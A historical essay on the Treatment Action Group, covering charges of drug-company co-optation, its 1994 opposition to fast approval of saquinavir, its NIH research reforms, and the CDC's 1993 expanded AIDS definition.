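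The protest against Astra is good evidence against critics who thought TAG cared only about developing drugs and not about who could afford them. It is weaker evidence that drug-company money didn't influence TAG. Nothing in the accounts suggests that Astra had given TAG money, and the protest came before the Burroughs gift to AmFAR. Burroughs also had little reason to object to a protest against a different company.

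The quarrel with Hoffmann-La Roche lasted longer and involved more risk. Roche owned the only tat inhibitor in development, a drug meant to block a protein that HIV needs to reproduce efficiently. In May 1991 the company suddenly postponed the first trial in people, and the Johns Hopkins researchers hired to run it could not explain why. Activists guessed that Roche wanted to avoid paying for another parallel track programme, having already given free ddC to more than 3,000 patients. Roche then announced that it would sell the drug to the highest bidder, changed its mind six months later, and made no visible progress during 1992.

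On 16 January 1993 members of ACT UP and TAG disrupted a Roche meeting for community representatives, and two people were arrested. Later that month the two groups threatened to boycott Roche's products, laboratories and home-care services. The members of the company's community advisory board also resigned. On 9 February activists from both groups chained themselves to gates and trucks at Roche's site in Nutley, New Jersey.

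Roche does not appear as a donor to TAG in accounts of this period, so TAG probably had no Roche money to lose. But activists could lose access, which mattered to them at least as much as money, because members of a company's advisory board got early information about drugs that some of them hoped to take. Epstein does not say who sat on Roche's board, so the board's resignation cannot be credited to TAG alone. Still, TAG was willing to break off polite relations with a company whose drugs its members might need, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that meetings had co-opted it.

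Researchers reported in June 1993 that the tat inhibitor had failed in trials. John James of *AIDS Treatment News* had earlier wondered why Roche took so little interest in its own drug and what the company might know that activists did not. If Roche had private doubts, they were justified. TAG had misjudged the drug, but a group captured by Roche would have been more likely to err in the company's favour. TAG fought Roche again in 1994, over the testing of another drug, saquinavir.

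### Later donors and the question of disclosure

Foundations supplied some of TAG's largest known grants. In 1998, the Royal S. Marks Foundation Fund awarded it $100,000 a year for three years, and HIV Plus's *Treatment Advocacy Gets a Boost* (2005) reports $1 million over four years from the Michael Palm Foundation, an AIDS and gay rights charity. TAG's chronology lists several such grants but no gifts from companies, not even the one from Burroughs.

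Drug companies were giving TAG money by the mid-2000s. *NIH HIV Panelist Harrington's Disclosue Failure*, an open letter by the San Francisco activist Petrelis (2006), cites TAG's 2004 annual report for "substantial" contributions from Roche, Bristol-Myers Squibb, Boehringer Ingelheim, Gilead and GlaxoSmithKline. Harrington was then on the federal panel that advised doctors how to treat HIV, and his entry in its conflict-of-interest statement listed nothing. Petrelis objected that readers of the guidelines could not learn about the grants there, but he did not object to the grants themselves.

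That is a fair complaint, even though Harrington's published view that many patients should wait for treatment suggests that the companies had not bought his advice on the question that most affected their sales. A doctor reading the guidelines should not have had to know his whole career to judge whether he was independent.

TAG had sometimes opposed companies on Petrelis's list. In 1999 it recommended that the FDA reject Gilead's drug adefovir, and the agency's advisers agreed by 13 votes to 1. In 2001 it gathered 600 signatures for a letter attacking Glaxo's efforts to block generic drugs in Africa. By then Glaxo had absorbed Burroughs Wellcome, an early TAG donor. It is unclear whether Gilead or Glaxo was funding TAG at the time. Both were listed as donors a few years later, so these fights evidently did not stop them from giving. The companies may have valued TAG's judgement or hoped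 to soften its criticism.

In 2005, some critics argued on various websites that TAG's ties to the drug industry had dulled its founders' activist spirit. Barbara Hughes, a TAG board member, dismissed them as "dead-enders" and "crackpots", according to HIV Plus' *Return Volley* (2005). Her quoted reply did not address drug-company money.

A reviewer in TAG's own newsletter was more candid. *A Call to Arms*, which discusses the physician Marcia Angell's case against the drug industry, said that reform would hurt "those among us" who had come to rely on companies for "little luxuries here and there (and maybe even some extra pocket money)". The reviewer named no one but presumably meant treatment activists. As early as April 1992, Burroughs sponsored a "Day of Dialogue" that TAG's chronology calls one of the first drug-company "junkets" for community activists. Small personal favours like these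 would not show up in an organisation's accounts, and they might influence an activist more than a grant that paid the office rent.

### TAG's current rules and funders

TAG now has rules on industry donations and on personal benefits to staff. *TAG's Policy on Managing Conflicts of Interest* (2019) describes a strict "firewall" between the group's funding and its positions. TAG accepts industry money only if the donor does not require it to support a particular policy. Staff must disclose outside income, and they may not keep speaking fees from the industry or own shares in drug or biotechnology companies. People who represent the industry cannot join the board. The tuberculosis programme takes no industry money.

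TAG also says that its positions have sometimes lost it funders. If a company stopped giving after TAG opposed it, that would be excellent evidence of independence, but TAG does not name these funders or say when they left. The rules are sensible, but they are poor evidence of what happened in the 1990s.

TAG's latest accounts suggest that company money is a modest part of its budget. Treatment Action Group's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives revenue of $2.27 million and expenses of $3.26 million. ViiV Healthcare, an HIV company majority-owned by GSK, gave $100,000 or more, and Merck's company foundation gave between $50,000 and $99,999. Together they gave at least $150,000, or about 7 per cent of revenue, though the share could be higher because the top donation band has no upper limit. The other donors in that band were the Gates Foundation, the Wellcome Trust, a Dutch tuberculosis foundation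 and a university project on long-acting drugs.

TAG still puts pressure on companies connected to its donors. In 2025 a tuberculosis community advisory board that TAG supports pressed GSK and other companies over the needs of patients. TAG also joined a demand for a generic version of a new HIV prevention drug at $40 a year. These were letters and statements, however, which companies can tolerate much more easily than protesters chained to their gates.

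### What TAG worked on

The critics have a stronger case about TAG's choice of work than about its positions. After the Nutley protest in February 1993, the chronology lists no TAG protest at a drug company's premises through 2002. The group spent more of its time on federal budgets, basic science and trial design. Drug companies had little to fear from a campaign for more public research and might profit from the resulting discoveries.

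Other explanations fit at least as well. Harrington and Gonsalves began their study of federal research in February 1992, soon after the drug failures of late 1991, when scientists did not understand how HIV destroyed the immune system. Harrington had also noticed that zaps were losing their force. From 1997 TAG moved away from a membership structure, which left it with fewer people to send to protests. The chronology is not enough to separate these causes from the influence of money, and doing much better would require TAG's board minutes or its letters to donors.

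Today foundations probably shape TAG's agenda more than companies do. Tuberculosis work, for which TAG refuses industry money, accounted for 57 per cent of its programme spending in 2025. Donors had restricted about $2.5 million of the money TAG used that year, so much of its work depended on what they were willing to fund.

TAG still uses disruptive protest. It reports eight acts of civil disobedience in 2025, and says its people were arrested while protesting against cuts to American health agencies and AIDS programmes. The cuts were an emergency for people with HIV, which is enough to explain why TAG protested against them. But the protests also defended public research and treatment programmes that drug companies depend on, so they do not show whether TAG would still use such tactics against a company that funds it.

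## Why did TAG oppose quick approval of saquinavir in 1994, and whose side did that put it on?

In June 1994 members of TAG asked the FDA not to invite Hoffmann-La Roche to apply for early approval of saquinavir. Saquinavir was the first protease inhibitor, a class of drug that blocks an enzyme HIV needs to make working copies of itself, and many people with AIDS wanted it immediately. Peter Staley believed that no AIDS activist had said "not so fast" about a drug before. Roche wanted quick approval, as did ACT UP and most other treatment activists, so the group accused of co-optation was opposing a drug company that its critics agreed with.

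### The bargain behind accelerated approval

Under accelerated approval, the FDA could approve a drug based on a surrogate marker that was "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, and the company had to prove that benefit afterwards. The experience with ddI suggested that this could work. Patients who switched to it from AZT gained about 15 T cells per cubic millimetre of blood in eight weeks, a small rise but enough for the FDA to approve the drug in 1991. A year later the same trial showed that switching had a modest benefit.

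The bargain broke down over Roche's ddC. In *Ten Texts on Saquinavir*, a collection of TAG's papers on the dispute, Harrington (2001) recalls serving as the community representative on the FDA's advisory committee in April 1992. He had seen no evidence that ddC was safe and effective, and in the one solid trial twice as many people had died in the first year on ddC alone as on AZT. But most of the activists who debated the matter the night before wanted the drug, so he voted to approve it for use with AZT. Roche promised follow-up studies and, by his account, never carried them out.

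Publicly funded trials then cast doubt on T-cell counts as a marker. In ACTG 155, whose results came out in June 1993, 42 per cent of patients on AZT, 43 per cent on ddC and 39 per cent on both became seriously ill or died. Chance could easily explain differences that small, yet the combination had raised T-cell counts more than either drug alone. The Concorde trial had also found higher counts without longer survival. Gregg Gonsalves later showed FDA officials a statistician's review of 16 trials of AZT and related drugs. Rises in T-cell counts had gone with longer survival in only two of them. Some of those trials were probably too small to detect longer survival, so the review may slightly understate the marker's value. Still, nobody could tell from a T-cell count whether a drug of this type would keep patients alive.

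In May 1994 Gonsalves sat on the committee that considered d4T, another relative of AZT. When the chair, Deborah Cotton, questioned an FDA official about the rules, he said they allowed evidence but did not require it. Gonsalves would not vote for the drug, but the FDA approved it on 24 June.

### Saquinavir and the letter to the FDA

Roche's case for saquinavir rested on ACTG 229, a trial of 302 people who had already taken AZT for at least four months. The investigators randomly assigned them to one of three drug combinations for 24 weeks.

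| | AZT, ddC and saquinavir | AZT and saquinavir | AZT and ddC |
|---|---|---|---|
| T cells up by 25, or by 25% | 63% | 53% | 33% |
| Virus grown from blood cells down tenfold | 44% | 9% | 22% |
| Major clinical events | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Deaths | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The three-drug combination did best on the markers, but fewer than 100 people had taken it. The ACTG's analysts wrote that the trial was too small to show whether better marker results meant less illness or longer life. Saquinavir with AZT raised T cell counts more than ddC with AZT but reduced the virus less often, so saquinavir did not look much better than ddC.

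Harrington had expected this. His seat on the ACTG's Primary Infection Committee let him see the problem in 1992, two years before the public did. When the committee discussed the trial, he complained that Roche had never found the highest dose patients could tolerate. Only about 4 per cent of each dose reached the bloodstream. An ACTG statistician also warned that the study could not detect a moderate effect. Harrington recalls that the committee's chair and the trial's lead investigator went into the hallway with a Roche representative to look at the company's figures, then came back and said the dose was fine. He wrote to the lead investigator that September, but she "politely brushed off" his letter, and his seat did not enable him to fix the problem.

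After Roche approached the FDA, eight activists wrote to David Kessler, the agency's commissioner, on 16 June 1994. Four signed for TAG and the others for GMHC, AIDS Action Baltimore and AIDS Action Council, a national lobbying group. In Treatment Action Group's *Letter to David Kessler, US FDA* (1994), they asked for a delay while the agency, its advisers, the company and people with AIDS discussed what evidence to require. They argued that too few people had taken saquinavir for long enough to judge its safety, that Roche's planned follow-up trials were too small, and that nobody had tested the markers on this class of drug.

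TAG also worried about how later drugs would be tested. Once the FDA had approved saquinavir, researchers might feel ethically obliged to compare every later protease inhibitor with it. If nobody knew whether saquinavir worked, a new drug that did equally well might still be useless.

Instead, they proposed a large simple trial, with these terms:

- **Who could join:** anyone with HIV and fewer than 500 T cells.
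- **Treatment:** one of two doses of saquinavir, or a placebo. Patients could also take any of the approved AZT-type drugs they chose, but no other protease inhibitor.
- **Outcome:** AIDS or death.
- **Access for the sickest:** a separate programme would supply saquinavir to people who had fewer than 50 T cells or for whom all standard treatments had failed.

Staley, defending the plan in POZ, said the original estimate was that the trial would need 18,000 patients if it studied people with higher and lower T-cell counts separately. With arms of equal size, 12,000 of them would have received saquinavir. The trial would therefore have distributed the drug as well as tested it, and TAG's slogan became "access and answers".

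### Why the trial had to be so large

The following calculation is an illustration, and its numbers are not TAG's. Suppose 10 per cent of patients on existing drugs develop AIDS or die each year, and a new drug cuts this to 7.5 per cent. Statisticians usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference (the trial's "power") and accept a 5 per cent risk of finding one that does not exist. The standard formula for the number of patients in each arm is then

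(1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.075 × 0.925] ÷ (0.10 − 0.075)² ≈ 2,000.

The figure 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent limit on false findings, and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The square brackets hold the random variation, and the last term is the difference the researchers hope to see. Because that difference is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of patients needed. A drug that cut the yearly rate from 10 to 5 per cent would need only about 430 patients per arm. With 300 per arm, the more modest drug would produce about 22 cases of AIDS or death, compared with 30 in the other arm, and the trial would have roughly a one in five chance of detecting the effect.

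Roche's plans had the same weakness. Its trial for people who had already taken AZT was to have about 300 patients per arm. The designers expected 25 per cent of those on ddC alone to fall ill or die within a year, and made the trial large enough to detect a drop to 12 per cent. Harrington pointed out that the only earlier trial to show a benefit in such patients had found an improvement of about 15 per cent. By the formula above, detecting an effect that size would take nearly 2,000 patients per arm.

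Cox, Davidson and colleagues (1994), in *A Report to the FDA Antiviral Drugs Advisory Committee*, called this looking only for "home runs". TAG thought several moderately useful drugs might together produce a large benefit, but only if trials could identify them. Large trials would also show whether new tests for the amount of virus in the blood predicted illness. If the tests did, the FDA could use them to approve later drugs faster.

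Letting patients take other drugs made the comparison less tidy, but random assignment would have spread those drugs evenly across the arms. Because patients could have kept their existing treatment, the design also met the obvious objection to a placebo. Manufacturing was a harder problem because protease inhibitors were difficult to make. In the summer of 1995, the three companies developing them offered a combined total of only about 3,600 places outside their trials. Roche probably could not have supplied 12,000 people in 1994.

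### The case for speed

Roche faxed the letter to scores of activist groups, according to Harrington. The dispute grew in mid-August, when the financial weekly *Barron's* ran an article on it with the headline "Do We Have Too Many Drugs for AIDS?" and a picture of Spencer Cox. Cox had not said there were too many drugs, but Harrington thinks the headline determined how people read the article.

Martin Delaney, the founder of Project Inform, led the opposition to TAG's position. He wanted the FDA to approve protease inhibitors as fast as possible, even if nobody would really know how well they worked (Thomas 1994, *TAG, ACT UP in Hot Fax War*). Project Inform circulated a statement calling it "a major step backward" to slow approval over questions about how best to use drugs. More than 50 organisations joined in defending accelerated approval.

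Delaney explained his reasoning most fully ten years later, in Frontline's *Martin Delaney*. He thought that people with a life-threatening illness needed different rules because they had little to lose from a drug that might fail. He accepted placebo trials for patients who had time to live, but not for people near death. He conceded that giving those people the drug made it harder to learn how well it worked.

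TAG could agree with most of that, because the separate programme it wanted would have given saquinavir to many of the sickest patients. The disagreement was over what to do if Roche refused. Roche had announced no such programme, and TAG could not make it start one or run the large trial. Patients might therefore get the delay without the programme or the trial. Jeff Getty of ACT UP/Golden Gate told Thomas he had expected a protease inhibitor to fill "a space in my medicine cabinet" by November.

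Other critics made a subtler charge of co-optation, that TAG's members had spent too long with scientists and been drawn into expert culture. G'dali Braverman, also of Golden Gate, said that an activist could lose sight of patients who needed an option now and start "trying to think like a scientist". Brenda Lein of Project Inform contrasted the New Yorkers with people like herself, who answered hotline calls from patients asking for drugs. TAG's members replied that many of them had HIV or AIDS themselves, which showed that they had a stake in the outcome but not that they still weighed evidence as other patients did.

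At an ACT UP meeting in New York in mid-August, someone passed round an unsigned leaflet that called TAG's members a "genocidal, patriarchal elite", and copies soon reached other cities. Donald Kotler, a doctor, told the meeting that he had not seen such bad feeling in years. Cox said the writers were either "too dumb to discuss the issues" or deliberately stirring up anger over personalities. It was absurd to call people "genocidal" when they were asking for a drug trial and a programme to supply the sickest patients. "Patriarchal" and "elite" repeated complaints from 1990 and 1991. Because the leaflet was unsigned, it is not evidence of ACT UP's official view.

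Staley's reply was about who benefited from quick approval. He described himself as a gay white man with an expert doctor and a stack of treatment newsletters, who could make good guesses about an unproven drug. In the Medicaid clinics of New York, Newark and Miami, he wrote, it was hard to find anyone with AIDS taking a combination of drugs, because most doctors would not bother with medicines that nobody had shown to work. He asked people like himself to give up an uncertain benefit for the good of the larger group and called this altruism.

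Staley's argument was close to what ACT UP's social activists had been saying for years about whose needs treatment activism served. But he was speaking for clinic patients without having shown that they agreed with him. He also assumed that doctors in those clinics would have prescribed a proven drug and that someone would have paid for it. Payment was doubtful, since Roche later sold saquinavir for $5,800 a year wholesale.

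### The hearing and the approval

TAG and its allies met Kessler and his staff on 11 July. They asked the FDA to warn on labels that a drug's benefit was still unconfirmed, to review development plans in public before the main trials began, and perhaps to fine companies that broke their promises. Kessler doubted he had the power to impose fines.

The agency's advisers held a public hearing on 12 and 13 September. More than 40 activist groups spoke, and some from the Midwest and the South said that neither New York nor San Francisco represented them. Harrington remembers two days of abuse, with TAG clearly in the minority. TAG's report to the hearing supported both accelerated approval and parallel track, and he says tempers cooled once people understood this. Rebecca Pringle Smith, who had been on the women's side of the earlier quarrel, co-wrote the report, so the sides in 1994 were not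 simply those of the 1992 split.

Kessler assured the audience that accelerated approval, the policy the critics had come to defend, would continue, and he promised companies clearer guidelines. TAG got the public discussion it wanted, and Roche did not apply for approval until August 1995.

TAG's letter may have had little to do with that delay. Staley wrote in 1994 that FDA officials had told the group the letter was unnecessary because they had already warned Roche that it was "jumping the gun". Harrington later credited the delay partly to TAG. Staley's account is probably more reliable, since he wrote it closer to the events and it is less flattering to his own group.

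The letter seems to have had more effect on Roche's trials. The company rejected the 18,000-person study but enlarged its trial for people new to treatment from a planned 1,800 participants to 3,300. The trial for people who had already taken AZT stayed at about 300 per arm. In early 1995 Harrington wrote that Roche had redesigned its trials partly in response to "concerns raised by us and others".

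The activists also jointly petitioned for an expanded access programme for saquinavir, which POZ (1995) describes as a truce between groups that had recently been fighting bitterly. Roche opened such a programme in 1995 and allotted places by lottery.

By the approval hearing on 7 November 1995, TAG supported the application. Harrington told the committee that Roche had largely met the conditions TAG had published the year before, though the access programme had started too late to supply safety data. He also said that the dose might be too low and the formulation was certainly not good enough, and he asked for a prominent warning about resistance. TAG backed approval of saquinavir both in combination and on its own, a slightly less cautious position than that of the FDA's advisers on the committee, who recommended it only in combination. One of those advisers, Bill Bahlman of ACT UP New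 York, criticised gaps in Roche's research but thought patients could not wait for perfect data.

The FDA approved saquinavir on 6 December 1995, according to Treatment Action Group's chronology, though other accounts give the day before or after. The agency took about 90 days, which POZ's *Protease Inhibited* calls a record.

### What later trials showed

In May 1996 Roche released results from its trial in people who had already taken AZT. Patients who took saquinavir with ddC survived longer than those who took either drug alone. TAG had been too pessimistic, since Harrington had called the trial's chances of giving clear evidence "slender". The effect was evidently large enough to detect with 300 patients per arm. He later objected that ddC alone was a poor comparison because nobody regarded it as standard care. That objection is fair, since the trial showed that adding saquinavir to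 ddC helped, but not how much it would have added to the best treatment available.

The result also strengthens the critics' case. Saquinavir could lengthen lives, so some people who died in 1995 might have lived longer if they had been able to take it. Steve Visscher, a New Yorker, got it through Roche's programme that August and took it with AZT and 3TC. His virus dropped almost to zero, and he told POZ that he could have died waiting for something better.

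A trial of ritonavir, a stronger protease inhibitor made by Abbott, better supports TAG's ideas about trial design. Harrington says TAG designed it. Patients took ritonavir or a placebo on top of whichever AZT-type drugs they chose, as in the saquinavir proposal. Among 1,090 people with advanced AIDS, 4.8 per cent died on ritonavir and 8.4 per cent on placebo. The FDA gave the drug full approval in March 1996, a day after its hearing. The design produced a quick and clear answer, but with about a sixteenth of the patients TAG had first wanted for saquinavir. Ritonavir was also closer to the "home run" that TAG had warned against expecting.

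TAG defends its intervention mainly on the grounds of drug resistance. In *From Acting Up to Acts of Congress*, Harrington argues that an earlier launch would have led thousands of people to take a weak dose, develop resistant virus and lose the benefit of the better drugs that arrived in early 1996. He cites ACTG 333, a trial of 72 people who had taken saquinavir for an average of about two years. Those who switched to indinavir, a stronger protease inhibitor, saw their viral levels fall by about three-quarters in eight weeks, much less than doctors expected from that drug. Those who switched to a better-absorbed form of saquinavir saw no fall at all.

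The trial supports the worry but does not prove that resistance to saquinavir caused the poor response. Patients were asked to keep their other drugs unchanged for those eight weeks, and adding one new drug to a failing combination would probably have worked less well even without saquinavir resistance. Resistance was not among the reasons TAG gave Kessler in June 1994. If the delay did protect people from it, that was partly luck, as Harrington partly acknowledges by calling the timing "fortuitous". Roche introduced the better-absorbed version in November 1997.

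### What the dispute means for the charge

The episode is strong evidence that Roche had not co-opted TAG. Roche wanted approval based on a six-month trial, and TAG asked the FDA to delay approval and require a far more expensive trial. A delay could have helped Roche's rivals, but TAG was also at odds with one of them, Merck. In July 1994, after a meeting about Merck's indinavir, TAG complained of "no access, no answers".

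The FDA is a more plausible candidate, because its officials already held the view that TAG was urging. Activists who asked for more evidence could have been useful to an agency that feared blame for withholding drugs. But TAG's main complaint, which it made publicly, was that the FDA had failed to enforce its own rules. Harrington also recalls that the official in charge of antiviral drugs looked "rather smug" when other activists attacked TAG at the hearing.

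TAG also gave reasons for its change of mind that anyone could check. ACT UP's treatment activists had fought for early approval before they knew how ddC, Concorde and ACTG 155 would turn out. TAG's critics looked at the same results and mostly disagreed with TAG about how much uncertainty a dying person should accept, which the trials could not settle.

TAG's critics shared Roche's aim of quick approval, but Roche had not co-opted them. Thomas noticed that they were in the "unfamiliar position" of defending multinational drug companies, although Delaney had argued for early access since the 1980s, long before Roche had a protease inhibitor to sell. If agreeing with a company were enough to prove co-optation, the charge would have applied to ACT UP in 1994 rather than to TAG.

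The complaint about elitism is much stronger. Thomas wrote that TAG had "the ear of the FDA", and Project Inform had to collect signatures to show the agency that most activists disagreed. Eight people had asked for a delay on behalf of everyone with HIV, and most of those affected heard about it from a fax or a magazine. Harrington later conceded that TAG "made a mistake by not consulting more widely in the community", and thought earlier discussion would have made other activists more understanding.

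Consulting other activists might also have stopped the letter. In 1992 Harrington had consulted a roomful of activists about ddC, voted as most of them wished, and regretted it. By 1994, he writes, he "no longer felt like going along with majority sentiment", and his colleagues in TAG felt the same.

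## What did each group achieve after the split?

Within eighteen months of the split, people on each side had won a major change in federal AIDS policy. The Centers for Disease Control (CDC) widened its definition of AIDS, as the Women's Caucus had demanded for years, and Congress adopted TAG's plan for running AIDS research at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Activists had been pressing for both kinds of reform before the split, so deciding how much credit either group deserves takes some care.

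### TAG's review of AIDS research

Derek Link proposed a review of the NIH's whole AIDS programme, and two other members of TAG carried it out in *AIDS Research at the NIH* (Gonsalves and Harrington, 1992). They set out to learn the programme as thoroughly as T+D had learned the ACTG, which was only one part of it. The programme cost $800 million in the 1991 fiscal year, about a tenth of the NIH's budget, shared among eighteen institutes, centres and divisions.

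The two men began at the Office of AIDS Research (OAR), a small office meant to coordinate these eighteen bodies. Its staff gave them a 750-page list of the 2,625 grants and contracts the NIH had awarded to outside researchers that year, along with two boxes of abstracts. The list and the abstracts came from separate databases that did not quite match, so the men ticked off the entries by hand. They also reviewed hundreds of projects in the NIH's own laboratories and compared the institutes' budget requests for 1993 with the amounts the President then asked Congress to spend.

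However, they read only abstracts, not full applications or results. They conceded that many projects "look good on paper", and they had learned at ACTG meetings how far a study could fall short of its description. Their method could show what the NIH was funding and neglecting, but not whether a particular project was any good.

Gonsalves and Harrington's main finding was that nobody was in charge. Anthony Fauci directed both the OAR and his own institute, NIAID, which spent 53 per cent of the AIDS money. He had little say over the rest, and two of the smaller bodies had refused to follow the OAR's suggestions. The scientists who reviewed grant applications judged each one on its merits, without considering what the field as a whole lacked. Gonsalves and Harrington thought this had produced much work on the virus and too little on how it destroyed the immune system. They also found little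 research on wasting and on damage to the nervous system.

The programme was also short of money. The institutes' directors had asked for $1.33 billion for 1993, but Fauci, the health department and the White House budget office each cut the figure, and the President requested $873 million. That was a 3.8 per cent increase, while the government expected research costs to rise by 5.1 per cent that year.

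Gonsalves and Harrington wanted Congress to double the NIH's budget and let the OAR move AIDS money from one institute to another. They also said the director of a stronger OAR should not run an institute, which meant Fauci could not keep both jobs.

Parts of the review read like the work of the ACT UP members TAG had left behind. It called single-payer national health care the precondition for giving everyone access to treatment, and expressed the hope that AIDS activists would leave behind "a movement for national health care and the democratization of research". This is evidence against Maxine Wolfe's accusation that TAG had separated medicine from politics, at least in its members' beliefs. Her accusation fits TAG's actions better, since its chronology for 1993 lists many meetings about research and none about health insurance.

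### From the review to the law

TAG's timing was lucky. Conservative opposition to fetal tissue research had stalled a bill to renew the NIH's legal authority, but Bill Clinton's election let it move forward. According to Harrington's *Activist Corpses Borne in Protest, Furtive Legislative Coups*, aides to Senator Edward Kennedy and Congressman Henry Waxman planned to put TAG's proposals into the new version. Kennedy introduced it on 21 January 1993 as S.1, the first Senate bill of the session.

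The directors of the NIH institutes held an emergency meeting and asked Bernadine Healy, who headed the agency, to propose a one-year study of the changes. Harrington thinks a study would have stopped the reform. Healy forwarded the directors' letter without endorsing it, and a Senate committee approved the bill unanimously on 26 January. At a House hearing a week later, three speakers from professional societies opposed the reform, and Harrington says some of the directors had arranged this. David Ho, a prominent AIDS researcher, testified in favour, although the NIH could have retaliated against him. Republicans on the House committee tried to remove the OAR's control of the budget, which would have left it powerless, but failed by one vote.

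On 17 February, eight days after the protest at Hoffmann-La Roche's gates in New Jersey, Harrington and Gonsalves watched from Kennedy's office as the Senate debated their proposals.

The Senate added to the bill an amendment by Don Nickles, an Oklahoma Republican, that barred immigrants with HIV, at a time when thousands of Haitians were fleeing to Florida. Harrington found it horrible to watch, but the Democrats could not stop it. The Senate passed the bill by 93 votes to 4, the House passed its own version by 290 to 130, and Clinton signed the law on 10 June. Walsh and Harrington write that the government's restrictions on visitors with HIV lasted until 2009. TAG did not want the amendment, and the amendment's supporters would probably have attached it to another bill. But the law that TAG counts as its first great victory also harmed people with HIV who had no influence over it.

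### Who deserves the credit, and for how much

The Institute of Medicine asked for stronger central control before TAG did, telling the NIH in 1991 that it needed better planning, coordination and evaluation in the director's office. The NIH Office of AIDS Research's *OAR History* credits "concerned scientists, legislators, and community representatives" without naming any group. ACT UP also claimed to have changed the NIH. Treatment Action Group's *House Republican Plan Calls for AIDS Research Dollars to Be Mixed* is fairly modest, attributing the result to the hard work of activists and scientists and "an unusual bit of luck".

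Even so, TAG deserves a large share of the credit. The Institute of Medicine had made a general recommendation, but TAG had a detailed plan and a coalition ready when Congress suddenly wanted a bill. The institutes' directors fought the plan, so they were evidently not about to adopt it on their own. This is the clearest post-split case of activists getting an institution to do something it would not otherwise have done.

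The new law let the OAR set priorities and determine the AIDS budgets of all the institutes. Harold Varmus, who had opposed the reform, became the NIH's director later in 1993 and had to carry it out. By March 1996 he was welcoming the office's evaluation of the entire programme, and he said it was "clearly" due, according to a government announcement reproduced by Science Blog (1996). A panel in that evaluation wanted to merge the government's networks for testing AIDS treatments, according to Treatment Action Group's *OAR Advisory Panel Would Meld 12 Trials Networks into One*. Gonsalves and Harrington had called in 1992 for the NIH to treat these networks as one.

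It is much harder to show that the stronger office saved lives. The office cannot have contributed much to the drug combinations that transformed treatment in 1996, because companies were already testing protease inhibitors in people when the law passed. Any benefit would have come later, through basic research, and nobody can say what the institutes would have funded under the old system.

### TAG and combination therapy

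Walsh and Harrington claim that TAG "played a major role in compelling" companies to study protease inhibitors faster. TAG did push for better trials, and the strongest example is the ritonavir study that Harrington says TAG designed. But TAG had also asked the FDA to delay saquinavir, which seems inconsistent with the claim that it sped companies up.

Harrington claims less for his four years on the ACTG's committees. Until 1992 he sat on the committee for opportunistic infections, whose younger researchers were open to activists. He says activist pressure helped force the ACTG to run the trials that established drugs to prevent or treat *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, fungal infections and an infection that causes blindness. These drugs must have kept some people alive until 1996. But Harrington was a member of ACT UP for most of his time on the committees, so the credit belongs to the movement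 before the split.

In 1992 he moved to the committee on drugs against HIV itself and found it much less open to pressure. TAG's main contribution there was criticism. At the Berlin AIDS conference in June 1993, the investigators of ACTG 155 presented its disappointing results on AZT and ddC, then argued that the combination had helped patients who started with more than 150 T cells. The trial was not designed for that comparison, and too few of those patients had fallen ill or died to support it. Link, who was usually mild-mannered, asked the presenter, Margaret Fischl, how much Roche was paying her to say this. Without evidence, the accusation was unfair, but TAG was right about the statistics.

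That December Harrington published *The Crisis in Clinical AIDS Research*, which criticised several trials, including ACTG 241. That trial had combined AZT and ddI with nevirapine, a newer drug, in people who had already taken AZT. Many of them carried resistant virus, which made the combination look weaker than it was. A later trial, INCAS, gave the same three drugs to people who had never taken AZT, and the virus fell below detectable levels in half of them, but those results appeared only in 1996. Ten years later, Harrington called it tempting but futile to wonder how many people an earlier discovery would have saved. He does not claim that his report brought INCAS forward.

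Companies and researchers deserve most of the credit for combination therapy, which cut the AIDS death rate by two-thirds in rich countries. TAG helped improve the evidence about which drugs worked.

### TAG's later work

TAG added tuberculosis and hepatitis C to its programme in its second decade. In November 2000 it ran three-day workshops on HIV treatment with the Treatment Action Campaign, a South African group. Walsh and Harrington say the workshops spearheaded work that led the South African government to treat more than five million people. That seems a lot to credit to workshops, and South African activists and their government must have done most of the work.

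The group's part in New York's plan to end its AIDS epidemic is easier to trace. In 2012 police arrested Harrington at a march on the White House and put him in a van with Charles King, who ran the charity Housing Works. The two came up with the plan in the van, and their organisations built the coalition that persuaded the state and city to adopt it. Housing Works had also grown out of an ACT UP committee, and ACT UP New York has worked on the plan too. Twenty years after the split, people from both traditions were pursuing the same policy, which centred on access to treatment.

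### The new definition of AIDS

The expanded AIDS definition took effect in January 1993, after a campaign of about four years under the slogan "Women don't get AIDS, we just die from it". CDC's *1993 Revised Classification System for HIV Infection and Expanded Surveillance Case Definition* extended the diagnosis to anyone with HIV who had fewer than 200 T cells per cubic millimetre of blood, or whose T cells made up less than 14 per cent of their lymphocytes, the group of white blood cells that includes T cells. It also added three illnesses to the list that qualified people with HIV for the diagnosis: tuberculosis of the lungs, recurrent pneumonia and invasive cervical cancer.

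Reported AIDS cases rose by 111 per cent, from 49,016 in 1992 to 103,500 in 1993, according to the CDC's update on the *impact of the expanded AIDS surveillance case definition* (1994). The CDC had expected a rise of 75 per cent. Cases that met the old definition fell by 2 per cent, and 91 per cent of the reports based on the new criteria relied on the T-cell count.

| Adult and adolescent cases reported in 1993 | Number |
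|---|---|
| Met the old definition | 48,000 |
| Added by the T-cell count | 50,500 |
| Added by the three illnesses | 5,000 |
| Total | 103,500 |

Much of the increase was a one-time effect, because doctors were reporting people they had diagnosed before 1993. Fewer people qualified for disability benefits than appear in the table, because a report to the CDC only counts a case and does not establish eligibility. *The Forward*'s "ACT UP changed AIDS activism" says hundreds of thousands became eligible for benefits and trials, which could be right only over several years.

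The women clearly influenced the outcome, but the CDC accepted only part of their list. Cervical cancer was the addition that answered them most directly. The three illnesses the CDC added did not include pelvic disease or endocarditis, an infection of the heart that the review in Schneps Media's *Gay City News* names among the women's concerns. A woman with pelvic disease would qualify only if her T cells were low enough. The T-cell rule accounted for most of the added cases, and the CDC adopted it partly because doctors had come to see the count as medically important. The rule applied equally to men, and women were only about a tenth of AIDS cases at the time, so most of the people the change added were probably men.

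The women's campaign changed the official status of more people within a year than any drug trial of the period had enrolled, though critics could call it a distraction from treatment. The women finished it without T+D, but as with the trials of opportunistic infections, most of the work came before January 1992, in the larger organisation.

### The McClintock Project

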